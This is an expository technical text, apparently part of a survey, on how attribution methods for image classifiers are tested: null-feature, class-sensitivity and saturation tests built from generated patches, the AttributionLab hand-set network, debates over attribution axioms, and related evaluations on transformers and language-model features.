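The term $x_2(1-x_2)$ is zero whether $x_2$ is 0 or 1, so $x_2$ is a null feature: removing it does not change the output, whether or not $x_1$ is present. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $1 - 2x_2$, which is −1 at the input, so a method that uses the gradient there gives $x_2$ as large a score as $x_1$, with the opposite sign. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the derivative falls steadily from 1 to −1, so its average is 0 and the integrated gradient for $x_2$ is also 0.

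The function min(1, $x_1 + x_2$) causes the opposite problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to illustrate saturation, where one input already brings the output to its maximum and another cannot raise it further. At (1, 1), setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. The gradient is also zero, because the sum is already above 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input averages 0.5.

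| Method | $x_1 + x_2(1-x_2)$: $x_1$ | $x_1 + x_2(1-x_2)$: $x_2$ | min(1, $x_1+x_2$): $x_1$ | min(1, $x_1+x_2$): $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither input of min(1, $x_1+x_2$) is null, since each changes the output when the other is absent.

A null feature isn't necessarily a dummy. In $x_1 + x_2(1-x_2)$, setting $x_2$ to 0.5 would raise the output by 0.25, so the function depends on $x_2$. The gradient of −1 correctly describes the effect of a small change in $x_2$, but it doesn't measure what $x_2$ contributed compared with the baseline.

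Integrated gradients can credit a null feature too. In $x_1 + x_1x_2(1-x_2)$, removing $x_2$ still never changes the output, but its integrated gradient is −1/6 because the path passes through values where $x_2$ affects the output. This doesn't contradict the proofs about integrated gradients, because they cover dummies rather than null features. A method can therefore fail a test with null features without breaking any axiom claimed for it.

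### A patch that should get no credit

The null-feature test uses two patches. One of them, $f_a$, raises the output for class $a$. The other, $f_{null}$, raises the output for class $b$ but should leave the output for $a$ unchanged. The search optimises both at the same time:

$$\min_{f_a} L^a_{f_a},$$

$$\min_{f_{null}} L^b_{f_{null}} + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_a,f_{null}\}}) - \Phi_a(X_{\{f_a\}})\big)^2 + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_{null}\}}) - \Phi_a(X)\big)^2.$$

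The squared terms penalise any effect of $f_{null}$ on class $a$, both when $f_a$ is present and when there is only noise. The search needs both terms because a feature can have no effect in one case and a large effect in the other. In min(1, $x_1+x_2$), $x_2$ has no effect when $x_1 = 1$ but can have a large effect when $x_1 = 0$. The term $L^b_{f_{null}}$ stops the search from settling on unchanged noise, which would be null for every class. The network responds strongly to the finished patch, but not in the output to be explained, so the patch can expose methods that highlight anything conspicuous.

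The number of combinations to check doubles with each added patch, so a null feature among ten would need 2⁹ = 512 squared terms instead of two.

Let $S_a$ be the attribution map for class $a$. Khakzar and colleagues define the score in words as the null feature's share of the total attribution, so lower is better. In symbols, this is

$$\frac{\sum_{f_{null}} S_a}{\sum S_a},$$

where the upper sum covers the pixels of the null patch and the lower one covers the whole map. Both published versions of the formula have $f_a$ in the numerator, which is the wrong patch. If a map gives 6 to $f_a$, 3 to $f_{null}$ and 1 to the noise, the intended score is 0.3, while the printed formula gives 0.6 and would reward methods for missing $f_a$. When a map contains negative values, the score can also exceed 1, because they reduce the total.

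A patch can be null even when its individual pixels are not. For example, if one pixel raises the output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing the whole patch doesn't change the output. A map that scores these pixels 1 and −1 is correct, and its scores sum to zero. But some methods, including Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps, report only the absolute value of each score, so the scores for the same two pixels would sum to 2 and count as a failure.

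Whether a feature is null also depends on the baseline. In $x_1 + x_2(1-x_2)$, $x_2$ is null compared with 0 but not compared with 0.5. Khakzar and colleagues say that their framework doesn't depend on the choice of reference, because they make each patch null relative to whatever reference they use. But a method that compares the image with a black one, a common baseline for integrated gradients, may correctly credit a patch that is null only relative to noise. A fair test would give such a method the same noise image as its baseline.

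### Explaining two classes from one image

An attribution map for "cat" should differ from one for "truck" if different parts of the image contributed to the two scores. Khakzar and colleagues test this property, class sensitivity, in two ways. In one test, the image contains a patch for each class, and the losses are

$$\min_{f_a} L^a_{f_a} + \big(\Phi_b(X_{\{f_a,f_b\}}) - \Phi_b(X_{\{f_b\}})\big)^2,$$

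$$\min_{f_b} L^b_{f_b} + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_a,f_b\}}) - \Phi_a(X_{\{f_a\}})\big)^2.$$

Each patch raises the output for its own class, and removing it while the other patch is present shouldn't affect the output for the other class. A good method's attributions should move from $f_a$ to $f_b$ when the class being explained changes from $a$ to $b$.

These losses are weaker than those for a null feature because they leave out what each patch does on its own. Suppose the output for class $a$ is 0 for noise, 10 with $f_a$, 4 with $f_b$ and 10 with both. These outputs satisfy the condition perfectly, but the Shapley values for class $a$ are 8 for $f_a$ and 2 for $f_b$. Khakzar and colleagues accordingly call $f_a$ the dominant contributor to class $a$, not the only one. A small overlap between the two maps may therefore be correct.

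They measure the overlap by taking the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel:

$$\frac{\sum_{p} \min\big(S_a(p),\, S_b(p)\big)}{\sum_{p \in f_a} S_a(p) + \sum_{p \in f_b} S_b(p)}.$$

Here $S_a(p)$ is the attribution to pixel $p$ for class $a$, and the upper sum covers the pixels of both patches. For example, suppose each patch is a single pixel. If the map for $a$ gives 8 to $f_a$ and 2 to $f_b$, and the map for $b$ gives them 3 and 7, the score is (3 + 2)/(8 + 7) = 0.33. The score is 0 if the attribution moves entirely from one patch to the other, and 1 if the two maps are identical.

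The other test has only one patch, which raises the output for class $a$ and is null for class $b$:

$$\min_{f_a} L^a_{f_a} + \big(\Phi_b(X_{\{f_a\}}) - \Phi_b(X)\big)^2.$$

This test is harder in one respect, because the image contains no other patch that could receive the attributions for $b$. A method that only highlights the most striking part of the image will highlight $f_a$ for both classes.

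For each map, Khakzar and colleagues divide the average attribution inside the patch by the average outside it. The score is the correlation between the ratios for class $a$ and those for class $b$ over many generated images. They take a low correlation to mean that the method distinguishes the classes well, but the correlation does not depend on how high the ratios are. Suppose three images have ratios of 2, 4 and 6 for class $a$ and 5, 3 and 5 for class $b$. The correlation is 0, which counts as a good score, although the maps for class $b$ concentrate on a patch that had no effect on $b$. The average ratio for class $b$ would show this error.

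### Two patches that each suffice

The saturation test reproduces the problem of min(1, $x_1+x_2$) in a real network. Two patches, $f_{a1}$ and $f_{a2}$, should each bring the output for class $a$ to the same constant $c$, and both together should give no more than one alone:

$$\min_{f_{a1}} L^a_{f_{a1}} + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_{a1},f_{a2}\}}) - \Phi_a(X_{\{f_{a2}\}})\big)^2,$$

$$\min_{f_{a2}} L^a_{f_{a2}} + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_{a1},f_{a2}\}}) - \Phi_a(X_{\{f_{a1}\}})\big)^2.$$

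Here $L^a$ is the version of the loss with a constant target. If the search succeeds, each patch has a Shapley value of $(c - \Phi_a(X))/2$, and Khakzar and colleagues expect a good method to credit both patches equally.

That expectation suits the Shapley value better than it suits integrated gradients. In min(1, $x_1 + 2x_2$), either input alone is enough to make the output 1, so the Shapley values at (1, 1) are again 0.5 each. But the integrated gradients are 1/3 and 2/3, because the output rises twice as fast with $x_2$ as with $x_1$ until it reaches 1. The symmetry axiom allows this because swapping the inputs would change the output at some intermediate values, so the unequal split is an error only by the Shapley value's standard.

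The score is the correlation, over many images, between the total attribution to $f_{a1}$ and the total attribution to $f_{a2}$, with higher values counting as better. This doesn't measure whether the two totals are equal. A method that gives the patches 10 and 1 in one image, 20 and 2 in the next, and 30 and 3 in a third has a correlation of 1. A method that divides a total of 10 almost equally, as 5.1 and 4.9, then 4.9 and 5.1, then 5 and 5, has a correlation of −1. Methods that satisfy completeness are especially prone to this problem, because the difference in outputs fixes their total. Dividing the smaller attribution by the larger for each image, then averaging, would measure the split more directly.

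### Making the search work

Without a constraint on the patch, the search easily gets stuck in poor solutions. Khakzar and colleagues therefore generate the patch with a deep image prior, the untrained network described earlier, and optimise that network's parameters instead of the pixels. The resulting patches look somewhat natural to people, which makes the maps easier to discuss but isn't necessary for the test. Khakzar and colleagues also move the patch around the image during the search so that its effect won't depend on its position.

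The hardest part is balancing the terms of each loss. A search that concentrates on raising one class's output may disturb the other class, while a search that concentrates on leaving the other class alone may never produce a patch that does anything. Khakzar and colleagues adjust the weights as the search proceeds. If $u$ and $w$ are an output with and without the patch that should have no effect on it, the weight of the squared term depends on

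$$\kappa = \tanh\!\left(\frac{|u - w|}{\min(|u|, |w|)}\right).$$

κ is about 0.2 for outputs of 12 and 10, and 0.96 for outputs of 30 and 10, so the term matters more while the patch still has a large effect. For the term that raises a class's output, κ is the class's softmax probability. A running average smooths the changes in κ, starting at 0.5 and moving a tenth of the way towards the current κ at every step.

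An initial phase only raises the output for each patch's own class. The weighting scheme probably needs this phase. Without it, if a class started with a probability of 0.001, the weight of the term meant to raise it would fall below 0.01 within 40 steps.

Setting up the images takes time, but researchers only have to do it once and can then test any number of attribution methods on them.

### Exactly null and nearly null

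The squared terms would be zero for a perfect null feature, but the search only makes them small. Khakzar and colleagues measure the effect of removing the patches after each round of optimisation and stop when it falls within a threshold. On average over 1,000 images, removing the patches still changed the output by 7.1% of its value in the null-feature, two-patch and saturation tests, and by 6.5% in the single-patch test. So their claim that the framework "guarantees" zero contribution is too strong.

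Suppose the output for class $a$ is 0 for noise and 10 with $f_a$, and adding the supposedly null patch raises it by 0.7 in either case. The patch's Shapley value is 0.7 out of a total of 10.7, so its correct share of the attribution is 6.5%. If the output for noise is 8 instead, $f_a$ contributes only 2, and the correct share for the supposedly null patch rises to 26%. Removing that patch from the full image changes the output by 6.5% in both cases, because the calculation divides by the whole output, not by its increase over the reference. The average therefore doesn't show how large an attribution to a null patch has to be before it counts as a mistake.

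DiFull and the networks with weights set by hand don't have this problem, because the irrelevant pixels have no path to the output or no effect on it by design. For the generated patches, researchers could use four forward passes to compute the two patches' exact Shapley values in each image, then judge attribution maps against those values instead of assuming a contribution of zero.

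## What generated test inputs show about attribution methods

Khakzar and colleagues (2022) used their generated images to test nine attribution methods on a network trained on ImageNet. The results differ widely between methods, but some of the differences come from how the scores work.

### Nine methods and their scores

| Method | How it makes its map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel |
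| Guided Backpropagation | Does the same, but lets only positive values pass back through each ReLU |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image |
| DeepSHAP | Passes approximate Shapley values back from the output, layer by layer |
| FullGrad | Combines gradients, activations and biases from all layers |
| GradCAM | Adds up the activation maps of a late layer, weighted by their gradients |
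| GradCAM++ | Does the same with a different weighting |
| IBA (information bottleneck attribution) | Replaces hidden activations with noise and keeps the smallest region that preserves the prediction |
| Extremal Perturbation | Searches for the smallest region of the image that preserves the prediction |

GradCAM needs a little more detail because its results stand out. If $h_{p,k}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, and the layer has $n$ positions, the map for class $c$ is

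$$M_p = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k h_{p,k}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_{p,k}}.$$

In GradCAM, a channel has a large weight if raising its activations would raise the class score. The weights therefore change with the class, although the activations stay the same. The last convolutional layers of a ResNet have only 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 image, so GradCAM enlarges its map to fit the image.

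The null-feature scores are averages over 1,000 generated images. Lower is better in the first three columns of scores, and higher is better for saturation.

| Method | Null feature | One patch, two classes | Two patches, two classes | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
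| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 | 0.469 | −0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.931 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

Extremal Perturbation, GradCAM and IBA assigned the null patch low scores. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that backpropagation through the early layers causes the high scores from DeepSHAP, FullGrad and the gradient. GradCAM also uses gradients, but only those of a late layer.

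### How a share can exceed 1

The null-feature score is meant to be the null patch's share of the total attribution, yet DeepSHAP's average is 1.03, which is possible because attributions can be negative. If a map gives 4 to the patch that matters, 3 to the null patch and −4 to the noise, the total is 3 and the null patch's share is 1, although it received less than the patch that matters. When positive and negative values almost cancel, the share can be very large. If 999 images each scored 0.5, one more image with a score of 530 would raise the average to 1.03, so the median would be a safer summary.

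FullGrad's score of 1.00 is harder to explain. In the test with two patches, its maps for the two classes were almost identical, so it must have divided the credit between the patches in much the same way for both classes. A null patch should then get about half of the total attribution. Khakzar and colleagues may have divided the null patch's attribution by the other patch's instead of by the total. Equal credit would then give a score of 1, which fits their comment that the worst methods seem to treat every feature in the image as important. This is only a guess, but either calculation would rank the methods in much the same order.

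Dividing by the attribution to an equally large patch, rather than by the total, would also give a better measure. When the total is the denominator, a method can score well by highlighting the noise. If the null patch measures 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, a map with the same value everywhere gives the patch 8% of the total. This useless map would score 0.08 and beat GradCAM, but it would score 1 if the denominator were the attribution to an equally large patch.

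The gradient can correctly describe the effect of a small change to a feature even when removing the feature changes nothing, as in the example $x_1 + x_2(1-x_2)$. Its poor score on the null-feature test therefore doesn't show that it is wrong. A researcher could check a gradient map's accuracy by changing the pixels very slightly and comparing the change in the output with the change the map predicts. The null-feature test does show that people shouldn't read the map as a list of contributions.

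### Coarse maps and earlier layers

Each of the 49 positions in GradCAM's map covers 32 × 32 pixels. A 64 × 64 patch can fill four positions, so the map has enough detail to separate two such patches. A 16 × 16 patch covers only a quarter of one position, and the map could not separate it from a null patch of the same size beside it. Large, well-separated patches therefore favour coarse maps. Any credit that spills onto the noise also improves the null-feature score, because it increases the total. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* includes very small shapes in its synthetic images to challenge methods with coarse maps.

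But coarseness can't fully explain GradCAM's success. GradCAM++, which differs from GradCAM in how it weights the channels, can use the same late layer and produce an equally coarse map, yet its null-feature score was 0.452.

GradCAM++ and IBA can also use earlier layers, where the maps are finer. Khakzar and colleagues compared four depths in a ResNet, from layer 1, nearest the image, to layer 4.

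| Method and test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++, null feature | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
| GradCAM++, two patches | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| GradCAM++, one patch | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |
| IBA, null feature | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| IBA, two patches | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| IBA, one patch | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |

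They conclude that these methods satisfy the axioms only at the final layer and recommend using deep layers. The null-feature and two-patch scores support this for GradCAM++. For IBA, layer 3 is about as good as layer 4 in those two tests, and layer 4 is the worst of all in the one-patch test. The results are a good reason to avoid the early layers, but not to prefer the last layer to the one before it.

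### One patch, two classes

Extremal Perturbation distinguished the classes best when an image contained a patch for each class. When the image contained only one patch, which was null for the other class, Extremal Perturbation scored 0.759 (lower is better), no better than integrated gradients. Only GradCAM (0.050) and, to a lesser extent, IBA (0.295) did well on this test. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that removal-based methods may highlight the only predictive feature in the image, even if it predicts a different class.

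Another possible reason is that Extremal Perturbation usually looks for the best region of a fixed size, a tenth of the image in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so it has to highlight something even when nothing in the image supports the class. A further possible reason is that it usually blurs the rest of the image, as it did in those tests, whereas the patch is null only compared with noise. Replacing pixels with the original noise instead would show whether using blur matters.

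GradCAM's low correlation of 0.050 doesn't prove that its maps for the other class avoid the patch. The published example is clearer evidence, because GradCAM's map for the other class lies elsewhere in the image.

### Two patches that each suffice

Guided Backpropagation has by far the best saturation score, 0.703. Khakzar and colleagues warn against taking this as a strength, because the method also assigned importance to null patches and produced similar maps for different classes. It may highlight both patches because it highlights everything.

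The correlation also doesn't measure how evenly a method splits attribution between the two patches. As the previous section showed, a constant split of 10 to 1 scores 1, while an almost equal split of a fixed total can score −1. Extremal Perturbation may be dividing a fixed total if its regions have a fixed size, so its score of −0.680 can't show that it selected one patch and excluded the other.

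The published examples show the method favouring one patch, as its design would lead us to expect. Either patch is enough to preserve the prediction, so the smallest sufficient region needs only one. The map correctly shows what would be enough for the network to give its answer. It is misleading only if the reader takes the other patch's low score to mean that the patch has no influence.

### Noise as a background

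In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues object to generated features, although Khakzar is one of the paper's authors. Images with two bright patches on random noise don't look like photographs, so the network may process them in an unusual way. The paper adds that it is unclear which parts of a generated patch contribute, and how.

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes a stricter view. It argues that explanations built with artificial inputs describe irrelevant behaviour if the aim is to understand a model on the data it normally receives. This would rule out much more than the generated tests. For instance, integrated gradients with a black baseline explains an ordinary photograph by computing gradients at a series of darkened versions of it.

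*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) distinguishes what caused a change in a network's confidence from what the network learned from its data. If replacing part of the input lowers a trained network's confidence, the replacement caused the drop. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned, and on unfamiliar inputs the change in confidence also depends on accidents of training, such as the random seed.

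The effect of removing a patch from a generated image is a fact about the network, however strange the image, so an attribution method that gets it wrong has made a mistake on that image. But the method may not make equally large mistakes on photographs. Khakzar and colleagues note that their framework would work even on an untrained network, so being able to generate the images is no evidence that they resemble the network's normal inputs. Generating the patches on photographs instead of noise, and repeating the test on networks trained with different seeds, would show whether the ranking of the methods stays the same.

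### AttributionLab: a network with known rules

Zhang and colleagues set up a network by hand to count coloured pixels, which avoids the uncertainty about what matters inside a patch. The network predicts whichever counted colour is most common in the image. Pixels of that colour raise its probability, pixels of the other counted colours lower it, and the background has no effect.

Attribution maps are scored on precision, the share of a map's total attribution (ignoring signs) that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the extent to which the map covers those pixels. A method passes if the harmonic mean of the two, the F₁ score, is at least 0.5.

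DeepSHAP passed only when the sign of its scores was ignored. It found the relevant pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour scores with opposite signs. These mixed signs may help explain its result in the null-feature test, because positive and negative scores partly cancel in the total, which inflates the null patch's share.

Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), and passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20). The two colours look almost the same to a person, but Zhang and colleagues had built the network to respond unpredictably, as a trained network might, to colours outside its data, including black. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, also passed only with the true background colour, but in a real network nobody knows which baseline is right.

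LIME scores whole segments of an image, and its results depended on how a separate algorithm had drawn those segments. It failed with one segmentation method, passed at 0.5 but not at 0.6 with another, and passed at both levels with a third, SAM.

GradCAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation passed when Zhang and colleagues considered only positive contributions and blurred the correct answer to allow for coarse maps. Extremal Perturbation had low precision because its region also included pixels that didn't contribute positively. It had the best null-feature score in the generated images, where a region could include a lot of noise without overlapping the null patch.

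The choice of test matters a lot. The methods that performed best and worst on large generated patches nearly swapped places in a second task, where the relevant features were single pixels. In this task, the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. The white pixels are scattered at random among black ones, so a method has to be accurate to the pixel. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were almost perfect. GradCAM did worse, and IBA, which had come second of eight in the colour task, came ninth of eleven entries, ahead of only a constant map and random values.

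Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check the common tests that alter an image and measure the change in the output. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and insertion adds pixels to a blank image according to their scores. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of *N* pixels and compares the change in the output with their total attribution. The table shows how well each test's ranking of the eight methods agreed with the ranking based on the correct answer, where 1 is perfect agreement.

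| Test | Unpredictable response to unseen colours | No such response |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Unfamiliar colours made every test less reliable and the insertion test useless. Even without them, the insertion test agreed only moderately with the correct ranking, so unfamiliar inputs are not its only problem. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only eight methods.

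A method that fails in *AttributionLab* can't be reliable for every network. Passing proves much less, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a network that counts pixels only partly resembles a trained classifier. The generated images allow tests on a real network, but researchers know only the approximate effect of each whole patch.

### Are axioms the right standard?

Both kinds of test assume that people agree on what a correct attribution is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are often too restrictive. They examine completeness, the dummy axiom (which they call sensitivity) and linearity. Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions.

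They prove that any method φ that satisfies all three can be written, for a smooth function $f$, as

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ the baseline and $x_0$ any point near which the function is approximated by a straight line or plane. $R$ is the error of that approximation. With $x_0 = x$ and a baseline of zeros, the first term is Gradient × Input, a simple method that multiplies each input by its gradient. If small changes to the function can change the attribution only by a limited amount, the other term satisfies

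$$\lVert \phi(x, R) \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2} L\, d\, M,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $M$ measures how strongly the function curves and $L$ depends on the method. For a linear function, $M$ is zero and all such methods agree exactly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that they may therefore share the known faults of Gradient × Input, such as its tendency to act like an edge detector.

For these networks, the bound is too loose to establish much. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so the bound is 75,264 × $LM$. The extension to ReLU networks first smooths the kinks in the function, but as the smoothed function approaches the real network, the curvature at each kink grows without limit, and so does $M$.

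The function $x_1 + x_2(1-x_2)$ shows that the difference can matter. At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Gradient × Input gives the null feature $x_2$ a score of −1. But another of their results implies that, for a sum of separate functions of each input, the three axioms require each input's score to equal the change in its own function. For $x_2$ this change is 0, so the axioms rule out the mistake that Gradient × Input makes.

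Their objection that the axioms are hard to modify is stronger. Requiring attributions to add up to the output itself, without a baseline, conflicts with the dummy axiom. For a function that always outputs 5, that axiom gives every input zero, so the attributions can't add up to 5. A local version of the dummy axiom conflicts with completeness. If a function is 1 when $x_1$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, small changes to $x_1 = 3$ have no effect, so the local axiom would give $x_1$ zero. But completeness with a baseline of −1 requires the attributions to add up to 1.

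Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and a continuity condition. They choose attributions for very simple functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build up the attribution of any continuous function from these. For two inputs between 0 and 1, one natural choice leads to

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\,dy.$$

Each input's score is the average output when that input stays fixed and the other varies. For $f = x_1$, the score of $x_2$ is 0.5 even though the function ignores it. Subtracting the average output over both inputs would correct this. The framework allows either choice, but researchers still need a reason to prefer one.

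Even a method that satisfies the null-player axiom can credit an input that the function never uses, because the axiom depends on how the removal of a feature is defined. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) discusses one such method, a version of the Shapley value that replaces a missing input with what the remaining inputs predict about it. Suppose again that $f = x_1$, and that the two inputs are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. At the input (0, 1), the expected output is 0.8 if only $x_2$ is known and 0 if $x_1$ is known. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is therefore (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

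The axiom requires a null feature to get a score of zero, but a score of zero doesn't prove that a feature is null, as *Null importance* (2026) points out. For example, if one of two features raises the output by 1 on its own and lowers it by 1 when the other is present, its Shapley value is 0. A method that passes the null-feature test can therefore give a score of zero to an influential part of a photograph.

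The generated tests are still useful, but this dispute limits what a failure means. The measured outputs can refute a claim that a method measures the effect of replacing a patch with noise. If a method is meant to measure something else, a failure shows only that its maps shouldn't be interpreted as measuring that effect.

### Tests on transformers

Transformers offer another candidate for an explanation, the attention weights that determine how strongly each patch draws on the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews evidence that very different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so the weights are not a unique explanation of it. Attention rollout combines the weights $A^{(\ell)}$ of all $L$ layers by multiplying

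$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big),$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the information that each patch keeps from the layer before. The formula doesn't contain the class score. Its map is the same for every class, so it would get the worst possible score, 1, in the test with two patches. Relevance propagation for transformers avoids this because it starts from the class score and divides it among the parts of each layer.

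Khakzar and colleagues say their framework works with any network for which the search can find suitable patches, but the search for visualisations has been harder in large transformers. Recent tests of attribution on vision transformers rely mainly on photographs. *DAVE* (2026) checks whether the highest scores fall inside marked objects, then removes pixels, starting with the least important, and tracks the class probability. *HiLRP* (2026) uses object outlines from one dataset and boxes around objects from another. It also reports that normalising images incorrectly for a given model severely reduced accuracy and invalidated all the attributions, so such errors can distort a comparison between networks.

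*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. This controls for differences between images, but the paper still compares the maps with outlines drawn by people. It also explains only the class each network predicts, so a method that gives the same map for every class would not be penalised.

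*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) uses a more controlled input, a completely black image, which contains no evidence for any class. It examines attribution methods that search for a map by optimisation. As in unregularised feature visualisation, the search can create evidence instead of finding it. With the vision transformer DeiT-Small, an unconstrained search on the black image led the network to the target class in 99.5% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a constrained search. The unconstrained figures for five convolutional networks were between 92.8% and 100%, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

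Attribution methods can also score sparse features inside a language model instead of pixels. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 such features with the effects of changing them directly. For a linear classifier, SHAP (a family of methods based on the Shapley value) and integrated gradients gave the same results, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem would predict. For a small neural network, their results were almost the same.

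The scores correlated moderately with how much a feature mattered (0.26 to 0.28), but not significantly with the direction of its effect. The linear classifier's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. DeepSHAP had similar difficulty with signs in *AttributionLab*.
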